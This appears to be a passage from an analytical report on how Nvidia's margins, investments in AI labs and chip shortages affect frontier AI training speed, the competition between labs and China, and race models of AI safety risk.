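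A lab with only $70 could buy all the equipment under either arrangement, so an investment can speed up scaling as much as a discount does when cash is short. The investment's cost to the lab's existing owners depends on what Nvidia's stake becomes worth. If the stake triples in value to $90, those owners will have given up $90 to get $30 of equipment. If the lab fails, Nvidia loses its $30, and the lab will have bought the equipment cheaply.

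Nvidia's investment adds compute only if nobody else would have provided the money on similar terms. Kress said that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's share purchases over roughly the same period came to about a tenth of that, and some were in companies that don't develop AI models. Labs could probably have raised much of the money they got from Nvidia elsewhere, although perhaps more slowly or at a lower valuation.

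### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because Nvidia gives money to companies that spend it on Nvidia's products. They argue that this makes demand look stronger than it is. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, counted $581 billion in supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings. He also noted that the average time customers took to pay had risen from 45 to 60 days. Nvidia says it gave longer payment terms only to large customers with good credit.

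Kress replied in August that compute limits the labs' growth, which "isn't limited by their technology or customer demand". She argued that Nvidia's risk is small because other customers could use the same equipment if a lab didn't need it. She also said that Nvidia makes no loans to the smaller cloud companies, and that outside lenders judge each project for themselves. Huang said his only regret was not investing more, and sooner.

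Nvidia's own money could fund a significant part of its sales, but not most of them. Even if every dollar of its share purchases in the six months to July had come back as orders, those orders would have made up 24% of its revenue. Kress expects the labs that Nvidia supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year.

The labs Nvidia supports buy about a quarter of its output, enough to affect the shortage. In August, Nvidia expected supply to allow 70% growth in the next fiscal year, while customers' forecasts implied 100%. If this year's sales are 100, next year's demand is 200 and supply is 170, of which the supported labs would buy about 43. Without those purchases, demand would fall to 157, which is less than supply. But the labs would have to cut their purchases by about 70% to end the shortage, which is unlikely while they earn several dollars for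 each dollar they spend on compute. Most of the demand therefore looks real, even though Nvidia helps fund some of it.

The critics have a stronger case about what would happen if demand fell. Nvidia's sales and the value of its shareholdings would drop just as guarantees and supplier contracts came due. Other customers would have little use for a failed lab's equipment if they already had too much. Investors have noticed the risk. In July, reports of a guarantee of up to $250 billion for OpenAI raised the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt from 0.40% to 0.82% a year, according to a fund manager whom Gerut quoted.

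The financing also makes it harder for customers to switch suppliers. OpenAI has its own chip and a large order with AMD, but with limited exceptions it can't install its own or AMD's chips at the Ohio campus. A smaller cloud company has to buy Nvidia's equipment to get the minimum payments. These terms could keep Nvidia's prices high for years after the shortage ends. AMD and Broadcom also offer financial help, so buyers can still choose which supplier to depend on.

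### What would survive a lower margin?

If Nvidia cut its prices by a third, it would have much less to invest in labs, but the labs would also need less. A quarter of Nvidia's expected revenue next year is about $175 billion, and a one-third cut on that amount would save the labs it supports about $58 billion if the full cut reached them. That is more than Nvidia had invested in frontier labs by August, and the labs wouldn't have to give up shares to get it.

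During a shortage, however, cloud companies might keep the savings from a price cut, whereas an investment goes straight to the lab. For the next year or two, Nvidia's investments may therefore help the labs more than a price cut would, but mainly by helping them outbid other buyers for the same chips.

The guarantees would still make sense for Nvidia. Filling the Ohio campus with Vera Rubin systems could bring in $170 billion of revenue and roughly $120 billion of gross profit, more than the $105 billion maximum it could owe under the guarantee. At a 50% margin, the same equipment would earn about $47 billion. That would still exceed the guarantee's average cost of $21 billion if Nvidia had a one-in-five chance of paying the full amount, although it might ask for a lower cap.

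Supply commitments would be harder to replace. The five largest cloud companies could sign more contracts themselves, since Kress expects their capital spending to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027. But each would risk misjudging its own needs, whereas Nvidia can move parts between customers' orders. Smaller cloud companies couldn't make commitments of this size. Cloud companies would probably replace most of the contracts for the next year or two, when they would be competing for parts that suppliers will make anyway. Contracts for 2028 and later are riskier, and suppliers need those before they will build new factories.

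## How much time has Nvidia's pricing cost frontier training?

A lab that pays too much for compute can still reach a given amount of it, only later. How much later depends on how fast its compute is growing. If lower prices would let the same budget buy *k* times as much compute, and compute grows *g*-fold a year, the delay in years is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, the same capital budget would buy 28% more compute. That is 2.7 months of growth if compute grows threefold a year (about 10% a month), or 1.8 months if it grows fivefold (about 14% a month).

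| Change in Nvidia's margin | Extra compute | Delay at 5× growth (months) | Delay at 3× growth (months) | Delay at 1.4× growth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 63% (price cut of a third) | 17% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 75% to 50% | 28% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| 75% to zero | 49% | 3.0 | 4.4 | 14.2 |
| 75% to 50%, all-Nvidia Vera Rubin site | 50% | 3.0 | 4.4 | 14.5 |

AI compute has recently grown mostly between threefold and fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, training costs 3.5-fold, and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. The last two multiply to about 5.2. OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The 1.4-fold column shows what would happen if budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved.

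The table's most important assumption is that someone could have made the extra chips. If factories were already full, the true delay would be close to zero.

The formula also assumes that the lab gets the whole saving. The estimated delay would fall from 2.7 months to 1.3 if the lab's cloud company kept half the saving, or if the lab spent only half its budget on Nvidia-based compute. The formula could also underestimate the delay, because a lab might spend more on compute if it became cheaper. If each 1% fall in cost led the lab to buy about 2% more compute instead of 1%, the delay would double.

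### Why a steady margin doesn't slow growth

These delays do not add up from year to year. If Nvidia's margin had always been 75%, a lab would have had 22% less compute in each year from 2023 to 2025 than at a 50% margin. Its compute would have grown just as fast in both cases, so it would have stayed two or three months behind.

Compute grows more slowly while Nvidia's margin is rising. If the margin goes from 60% to 75% and unit costs don't change, Nvidia's price rises by 60%, because a product that costs $40 to make sells for $160 instead of $100. At Nvidia's current share of data center costs, that raises the capital cost of the whole site by about 20%. If the increase took two years, a lab whose compute would have grown threefold a year would see it grow about 2.7-fold a year instead. Once the margin stopped rising, growth would return to threefold a year, but the lab would remain about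 two months behind.

Nvidia's company-wide margin rose at the start of the AI boom, from below 60% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to about 75% two years later. Part of the rise came from selling more data center chips and fewer gaming chips, so the prices of comparable products probably rose by less than 60%.

Epoch AI's data are consistent with a temporary slowdown. The performance buyers got per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as they moved to Blackwell. But most buyers were choosing chips from the same generation during the flat period, which would explain much of the flatness even if Nvidia's margin had not changed.

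### What if compute growth slows after 2028?

A one-off gain in compute is worth more time when compute grows slowly. Nesov (2025) gives a reason to expect slower growth in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing speed, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year.

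Most of that growth came from larger budgets. Nesov calculated that the cost of a frontier training system was rising about 2.35-fold a year, which would take it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought $770 billion impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Without larger budgets, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems could grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

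Readers replied that falling chip margins would lessen the slowdown. In a later forum discussion, one of them expected a one-off fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin gradually disappeared. That figure is correct for the chips alone, since cutting a 75% margin to zero reduces their price to a quarter. Nesov answered that the margin was only about a quarter of a data center's cost and would not fall to zero.

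Removing a quarter of the cost buys a third more compute, which is worth about ten months at 1.4-fold annual growth. A fourfold gain would be worth just over four years. If Nvidia's gross profit is a third of capital cost, the larger estimate, the gain is 49%, or 14 months. Nesov was right about the size of the effect under either estimate.

The correction also lowers the reader's forecast for annual growth in compute per dollar until 2045, from about 1.4-fold to about 1.34-fold. The earlier forecast included around 7% a year from the fourfold gain, but a 49% gain spread over the same 20 years adds only 2% a year.

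Nesov had earlier allowed for a larger saving, of up to 2.8 of the 22 years. Under the original post, he suggested that avoidable chip margins might be at most 60% of the cost of a training system. This upper limit was deliberately generous, as it assumed that 90% of the price of an H100 server was profit and that the buildings and power equipment cost only about $5,000 per chip.

The readers still had a point about timing. If spending stopped growing, Nvidia would have unsold chips and more reason to cut prices. A fall in its margin from 75% to 50% over three years would raise compute growth in that period from 1.4-fold to about 1.5-fold a year. The benefit of a price cut before 2028 would also last, because a lab with 28% more compute in 2028 would still have 28% more in 2032. By then, that would be a lead of nearly nine months instead of two or three.

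Another reason to expect slower growth later in the decade is that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers how long that can last. If the two labs start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than everyone else, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year.

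Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a lab that started later could use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. If training compute has been growing fivefold a year, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer.

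A slowdown in the growth of training compute would make Nvidia's margin more important if the cause were a shortage of money at the labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scenario in which large AI investments fail to earn enough revenue, companies cut back, and training compute grows much more slowly than fivefold a year. Cheaper chips would then help each lab directly. If the cause were a lack of chip factories, a lower price would still add very little compute. Factories look like the more probable limit for the next two or three years.

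### Did Google scale faster with cheaper chips?

Google trains its models mainly on TPUs, so it avoids Nvidia's margin on most of its compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that TPUs cost Google DeepMind less than half what a customer pays to rent comparable Nvidia chips. With the same budget as a lab that rents Nvidia chips, DeepMind would have twice as much compute. That would put it six months ahead if training compute grows fourfold a year.

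Epoch AI measures each lab's compute in H100-equivalents, which count chips by their peak speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

| Lab | Main chips | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | TPUs | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7× |

DeepMind did not scale faster than OpenAI on these estimates. That alone is weak evidence about the effect of prices, because a steady cost advantage should give a lab more compute at any time, not faster growth. It is more informative that DeepMind had about 9% less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, although it paid far less for each chip.

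The estimates for DeepMind are very uncertain, however. Its compute at the end of 2025 could have been between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. For 2024, Epoch AI calls its own estimate of DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess".

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, but about half of it went to its cloud business, and it also needed some for search, advertising and other products. DeepMind probably got a little under half of the total, including the compute that serves its models to users. OpenAI, by contrast, had no other business competing for its chips.

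When another customer is waiting, Google gives up revenue by keeping a TPU for itself. An Ironwood chip costs Google about $1.03 an hour to run, but Anthropic pays an estimated $1.60 an hour to rent one, so the cost of letting DeepMind use the chip is closer to $1.60 than to $1.03. Nvidia's prices help determine what the waiting customer will pay, so they affect Google's decisions even when Google uses its own chips.

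After the release of Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that Google Cloud was giving up short-term revenue so that DeepMind could have more compute, according to *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account by 龙. He said that staying at the frontier was not negotiable, but he also thought that some scarcity pushed researchers to find more efficient methods.

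Company-wide figures fit better with the idea that cheaper chips spread faster. During 2025, Google's stock of TPUs grew about fourfold, from 916,000 to 3.73 million H100-equivalents, while its stock of Nvidia chips grew about 2.8-fold. But Google would have chosen TPUs for much of this growth whatever Nvidia charged, because it designs its models and software around them. It also buys many of its Nvidia chips for cloud customers who ask for them.

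Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 but ended the year with 68% as much capacity. Cheaper Trainium chips and TPUs could explain part of the gap. Anthropic may also have added most of its chips late in the year, in which case it paid for them for only a few months.

Cheap chips did not guarantee good models either. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026). DeepMind recovered in the autumn, and its new head credited recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to help build their successors. Chip prices are clearly not the main difference between the leading labs, but we can't tell from Google's experience whether Nvidia's margin delayed its customers by one month or three.

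### From compute to capability

A two-month delay in compute may delay AI capabilities by less than two months, because models also improve through better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines chips, spending and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, 28% more compute would be worth 1.3 months of progress if algorithms improved equally fast however much compute labs had.

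But labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which compute contributes in both ways. They measure capability by time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for the software tasks that AI agents can complete with 50% reliability. The research group METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

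In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve faster with more experimental compute, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After an adjustment period, this gives

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = \varepsilon\left(\frac{d\ln C}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d\ln E}{dt}\right)$$

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *E* is experimental compute. The paper estimates *ε* at about 0.45, so 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45% if the algorithms stay the same. The ratio *λ*/*β* describes how much experiments improve algorithms, and is about 0.95 on an estimate for OpenAI. A 1% rise in both kinds of compute therefore lengthens the horizon by nearly 0.9% in the long run.

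If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves. If the number of human researchers keeps growing, the reduction is only slightly smaller, at 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI systems, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The systems within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The systems' time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and two families are not much evidence, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

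The paper applies the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI agents that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays would be longer.

These delays are so long because growth stays slow for years. A steady margin has a much smaller effect. In the same model, 28% more compute for both training and experiments would eventually lengthen the time horizon by about 24%, which is 2.2 months of progress at the seven-month doubling time. About half of that gain would come from larger training runs, and the rest would follow as labs found better algorithms.

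It is unclear how quickly the second half would arrive. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress takes months to adjust halfway to a change in compute growth. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if labs froze both compute and hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. If the commenter is right, some of the experiments that labs could not afford in 2024 would have produced results only in 2026 or later.

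Researchers also disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, predicts that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, but that labs would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many past improvements helped large training runs far more than small ones, which makes it harder for labs to compensate this way.

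*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns that finding into a simple model. Better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so capability can rise no higher than the square of training compute. With 28% more compute, this ceiling is 64% higher, but it also rises faster each year as compute grows, so the extra compute is still worth two or three months. The paper adds that labs may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to keep scaling up, and that they might have looked for different ones if compute had been scarcer.

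All these estimates would be too low if AI systems began to do most AI research themselves. Progress would then come mainly from software, and the amount of compute available for experiments would determine its speed. According to one estimate posted on LessWrong, a tenfold cut in a lab's research compute would make progress about six times slower (likely range 3.5 to 8). If smaller changes scale the same way, 28% more compute would make progress about 21% faster, and two years of progress would take about four months less. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that compute, not research labor, is always the limit.

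### Why a late training run costs so little time

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks but continue its other research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thought that estimate was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

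A six-week delay to one run sets back capabilities so little because researchers can use the chips for experiments in the meantime and start the run later with better algorithms. High chip prices, by contrast, leave a lab with fewer chips for everything it does, so losing two months of compute growth would set back capabilities by much more than delaying one training run by two months.

The same forecast suggests that how labs use their models can matter as much as chip prices. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland projects that if it did so throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months, which is similar to the delay the formula gives for Nvidia's margin if supply were unlimited.

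### What has the margin cost so far?

From 2023 to 2025, Nvidia's pricing probably delayed the labs that relied on its chips by about a month. At OpenAI's fourfold growth, cutting Nvidia's margin to 50% would have put labs 2.1 months ahead if factories could have made all the extra chips. But supply was limited, and if labs could have got only half of the extra compute, the delay was about 1.1 months. The assumption of half is a judgment, and a delay of anywhere from a week or two to two months is plausible.

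The largest training runs may have been delayed by less than that, because they used only a small share of the labs' research budgets. High prices probably did more harm by limiting the number of experiments. The delay was also shorter for Anthropic, which relied heavily on Trainium and TPUs, and Google lost very little time directly.

Nvidia's margin has probably caused almost no delay to frontier training in 2026, and no more than a week or two, because the labs have been short of chips rather than money. The price increase planned for early 2027 should not add much delay. A 15% rise would raise the capital cost of a data center by nearly 7%, which would delay training by two to three weeks at most, and by less while labs can pay for it out of revenue.

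The shortage has delayed frontier training far more than Nvidia's pricing has. Pichai said in the autumn that every company wanted twice as much compute as it had planned for, and that customers were finding it extremely difficult to secure capacity for 2027. With compute growing fourfold a year, a lab that has half the compute it wants is six months behind.

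## Would cheaper accelerators widen the race or intensify it at the top?

A lower chip price would help every developer that buys chips, so it wouldn't necessarily help a small developer catch up with a large one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. Under the access effect, training a model to a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Under the performance effect, developers can train a better model on the same budget, including those with the largest budgets.

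They illustrate this with a large AI company, a mid-sized company and an individual. As costs fall, the large company reaches a new capability first, followed by the mid-sized company and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to something better.

Training costs fall quickly even without a price cut from Nvidia, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. At that rate, ordinary progress would take just over two months to match the 28% more compute that a 50% Nvidia margin would bring.

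### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and both triple their compute every year. The time between the leader reaching some amount of compute and the follower reaching it is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

where *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's and *g* is yearly growth. Here the gap is about 25 months. If both get 28% more compute, both reach the next level 2.7 months sooner and the follower is still 25 months behind. The gap changes only if one of them gains more than the other.

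| Who gains from the price cut | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or both equally | 10 | 25.2 |
| Both, but the leader uses Nvidia for only half its compute | 8.8 | 23.7 |
| Only the follower | 7.8 | 22.4 |
| Only the leader | 12.8 | 27.9 |

The row with a half-Nvidia leader most closely matches Anthropic, which also uses TPUs and Trainium. Pilz and colleagues point out that custom chips give large developers a cost advantage over small ones. A lower Nvidia margin would shrink that advantage, but the advantage would grow if cloud companies passed the saving on only to their largest customers.

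A follower whose compute grows slowly gains more time from the same price cut. If its compute doubles each year, 28% more compute equals 4.3 months of growth for the follower and 2.7 months for the leader, so the gap shrinks by 1.6 months. But because the leader's compute grows faster, the gap also widens by about seven months a year and would return to its old size within three months. This has been the usual pattern in AI. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than everyone else and now publish fewer of their algorithms.

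Followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them has added almost nothing since. Rapidly diminishing returns also help followers catch up. Even then, a leader can keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a very small lead can be worth a great deal.

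### Who is getting the compute?

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to tentative estimates by Epoch AI. It estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the chips then in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together 15% to 20%. Adding xAI brings the total to between 20% and 30%. Compute outside the five labs ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

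The two leaders are getting a higher share of new capacity, which Dylan Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast at about 30% in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027. His gigawatt figures imply a lower share for 2026. If each lab grew from about 2 gigawatts to slightly more than 5, together they added a bit over 6 of the year's 30 gigawatts, or about a fifth. To take 30%, each would have to finish the year with about 6.5 gigawatts.

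He also expects the two labs to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, which requires a further jump in their share. If they take 30% of the new gigawatts in 2026, 45% in 2027 and half in 2028, they would hold about 35% of a world total of just over 200 gigawatts. New chips do more work per watt, and if that improves 1.4-fold a year, the labs' share of computing power would be a little over 40%. Taking three quarters of the capacity added in 2028, instead of half, would raise that share to about 55%. Patel doubts they could buy that much at close to current prices, and he isn't sure that Google, Meta and Amazon would be willing to sell it.

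### Does expensive compute keep rivals out?

Expensive compute favors the companies that earn the most from it. Suppose a small company earns $20 million a year from each megawatt by running a free Chinese model for paying customers, while a frontier lab earns $50 million. If a megawatt costs $12 million a year, both make money. If it costs $25 million, the small company loses $5 million per megawatt and has to stop, but the lab still makes $25 million and can take over the capacity. Patel thinks almost anyone can cover the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million, so the labs would have to pay much more to buy up most of the supply.

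Nvidia's margin is only a small part of this barrier while chips are scarce, because a cloud company could keep the saving from a price cut and still rent to the lab offering $25 million. Once supply catches up, competition between cloud companies should bring rents down toward cost, and the small company would benefit from cheaper chips.

Most entrants would still be unable to train a frontier model from scratch even if accelerators were cheaper. Training costs are rising so fast that they would cancel out a 22% saving from cheaper Nvidia chips within about four months. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. They think most other states can realistically aim to run advanced models but not to train them.

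Chinese labs are the best evidence that a developer can stay close to the frontier without much compute. According to Patel, the leading ones have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has much more. Anthropic was due to have over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much. If compute alone determined progress and grew threefold a year, a 25-fold difference would put these Chinese labs almost three years behind. Patel says they are much closer than their compute would suggest.

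According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. That is 35 times the $141 million MiniMax spent over a twelve-month period and 23 times the $216 million Z.ai spent over a period of the same length.

Followers can save money by skipping experiments the leader has already paid for. They can read published research, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. A lab that copies should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share was also close to OpenAI's when Denain and Wu left its video models out of the final runs, although that calculation understates the share. They consider the evidence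 inconclusive.

The remaining gap is largest on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best closed models gained full control of the target program about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

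Expensive compute therefore hinders labs trying to lead much more than those trying to follow. Following could become harder if leading labs keep their best models to themselves, because rivals can't distill a model they can't use. Chip prices would then matter more to followers, who would have to run more experiments of their own.

### What compute costs in China

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the cost of building a 400-megawatt data center and running it for three years. The American version uses Nvidia's GB200 racks. The Chinese versions use either Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system or Nvidia's H200, an older chip that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The last row divides each total cost by the data center's estimated training speed, in PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP per second).

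| | US, GB200 | China, Huawei | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction ($bn) | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Computing hardware ($bn) | 5.60 | 4.16 | 13.83 |
| Electricity and staff, three years ($bn) | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Total ($bn) | 10.38 | 6.94 | 16.61 |
| Training speed (thousand PFLOP/s) | 248 | 128 | 227 |
| Cost per PFLOP/s | $42,000 | $54,000 | $73,000 |

China's cheaper construction and electricity don't offset its higher hardware costs per unit of compute. By ChinaTalk's totals, compute costs about 30% more with Huawei's system than in the American data center, and about 75% more with the H200. ChinaTalk concludes that the H200 would give China similar compute per dollar, but these figures don't support that.

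The results depend heavily on hardware prices. ChinaTalk assumes a server with eight H200s costs $450,000. Even at $322,500, the low end of its range, the H200 data center would cost about 35% more per unit of speed than the American one. If a GB200 rack costs $3.4 million, as Bernstein estimated, instead of ChinaTalk's $2.6 million, Huawei's disadvantage falls to about 11%. The comparison infers speed from memory bandwidth, which probably understates the GB200's training performance.

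Chinese labs may be unable to buy accelerators at any of these prices. Huawei relies on a shrinking stockpile of foreign memory and can't make many systems. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent cut its capital spending by 25% in a year because it couldn't get enough chips.

Export controls make the price Chinese labs pay for chips differ from the price Nvidia charges. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000, but so few reach China that a lab there will pay a smuggler $45,000. If Nvidia cuts its price to $20,000 and no more chips get through, the lab still pays $45,000 and the smuggler's margin rises from $15,000 to $25,000 per chip. The US government also takes 25% of the revenue from legal sales, so Nvidia would have to charge a third more to receive the same amount per chip.

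Chinese labs that rent Nvidia chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, could still benefit from a price cut. ChinaTalk leaves out both these rentals and smuggling, so it is weak evidence of what these labs pay on average.

The shortage shows up in China's share of new capacity. Patel says China accounted for 30% to 35% of the AI compute added worldwide in 2022 and now accounts for less than 10%. He attributes the fall partly to export controls and partly to Chinese investors' greater reluctance to fund startups. He expects Chinese chip production to grow quickly from 2028 and thinks the country could add 50 gigawatts in 2029. If most of that capacity used Chinese chips, it might provide only as much compute as 20 gigawatts of American ones.

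### What models of technology races predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so teams can improve their odds by taking fewer precautions. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus its safety level.

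The teams also differ from indifferent competitors in their "enmity", *e*. At zero, a team doesn't mind who wins. At one, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the risk of disaster with *n* teams is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

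More teams also mean more risk when every team knows the others' capabilities, but they can lower the risk when each team knows only its own. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the risk then falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

If cheaper chips brought in more developers, this model would mostly predict more danger. But some of its assumptions fit AI development badly. Labs get much of their capability by buying compute, so a new entrant would usually start far behind OpenAI instead of having its capability drawn at random from the same range. AI development also has no single finish line, since labs release one model after another, copy each other and share the market.

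Labs that compete repeatedly may be able to slow down together if each can see what the others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race that unfolds over time, in which rivals see a firm's progress only once it deploys a model. The longer a firm takes to deploy, the bigger the lead it can build in secret, and the harder it is for firms to sustain a slower pace.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that extra labs make a race more dangerous. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A lab that goes faster improves its chance of commercial leadership but bears only part of the added risk. In Gan's illustration, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% scenario from other forecasters and built it into the model, so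 the direction of change is more informative than the levels.

Gan assumes that each lab keeps the same compute when another joins, which is unrealistic during a chip shortage. The result also depends on how risk adds up across labs. If every new lab adds its own fixed risk, labs may put a smaller share of compute into capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, because there were more labs.

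Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to modeling a shortage by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms. When there are more firms, more of that pool goes to speed and less to safety. They also find that giving each firm more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Risk may fall if there are few firms, because they can put more resources into both safety and speed, but it rises if there are many.

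Cheaper accelerators could change both the number of firms and the resources each has. In this model, the access effect makes the race riskier, while the performance effect could make it safer if there are still only a few labs. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, reports that Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

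Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the price of compute directly into a race model. A lab splits its compute between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*, where *s* is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

*X* is the compute spent on each, and *A* and *B* are constants. A higher *θ* means that more capable systems are harder to make safe. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling the compute for both purposes raises the odds of safety by 19% when *θ* is 0.5 but lowers them by 16% when *θ* is 1.5. If the labs are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Nobody knows *θ* for frontier models, so cheaper compute could make them more or less safe. The model also keeps the number of labs fixed, which leaves out the access effect.

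Jensen and colleagues find that a small discount for one lab can be worse than none, because it may intensify the race. A very large discount makes the race safer, because the favored lab gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to cut corners on safety. That result depends on the favored lab using its lead for safety and on its rivals being unable to copy it.

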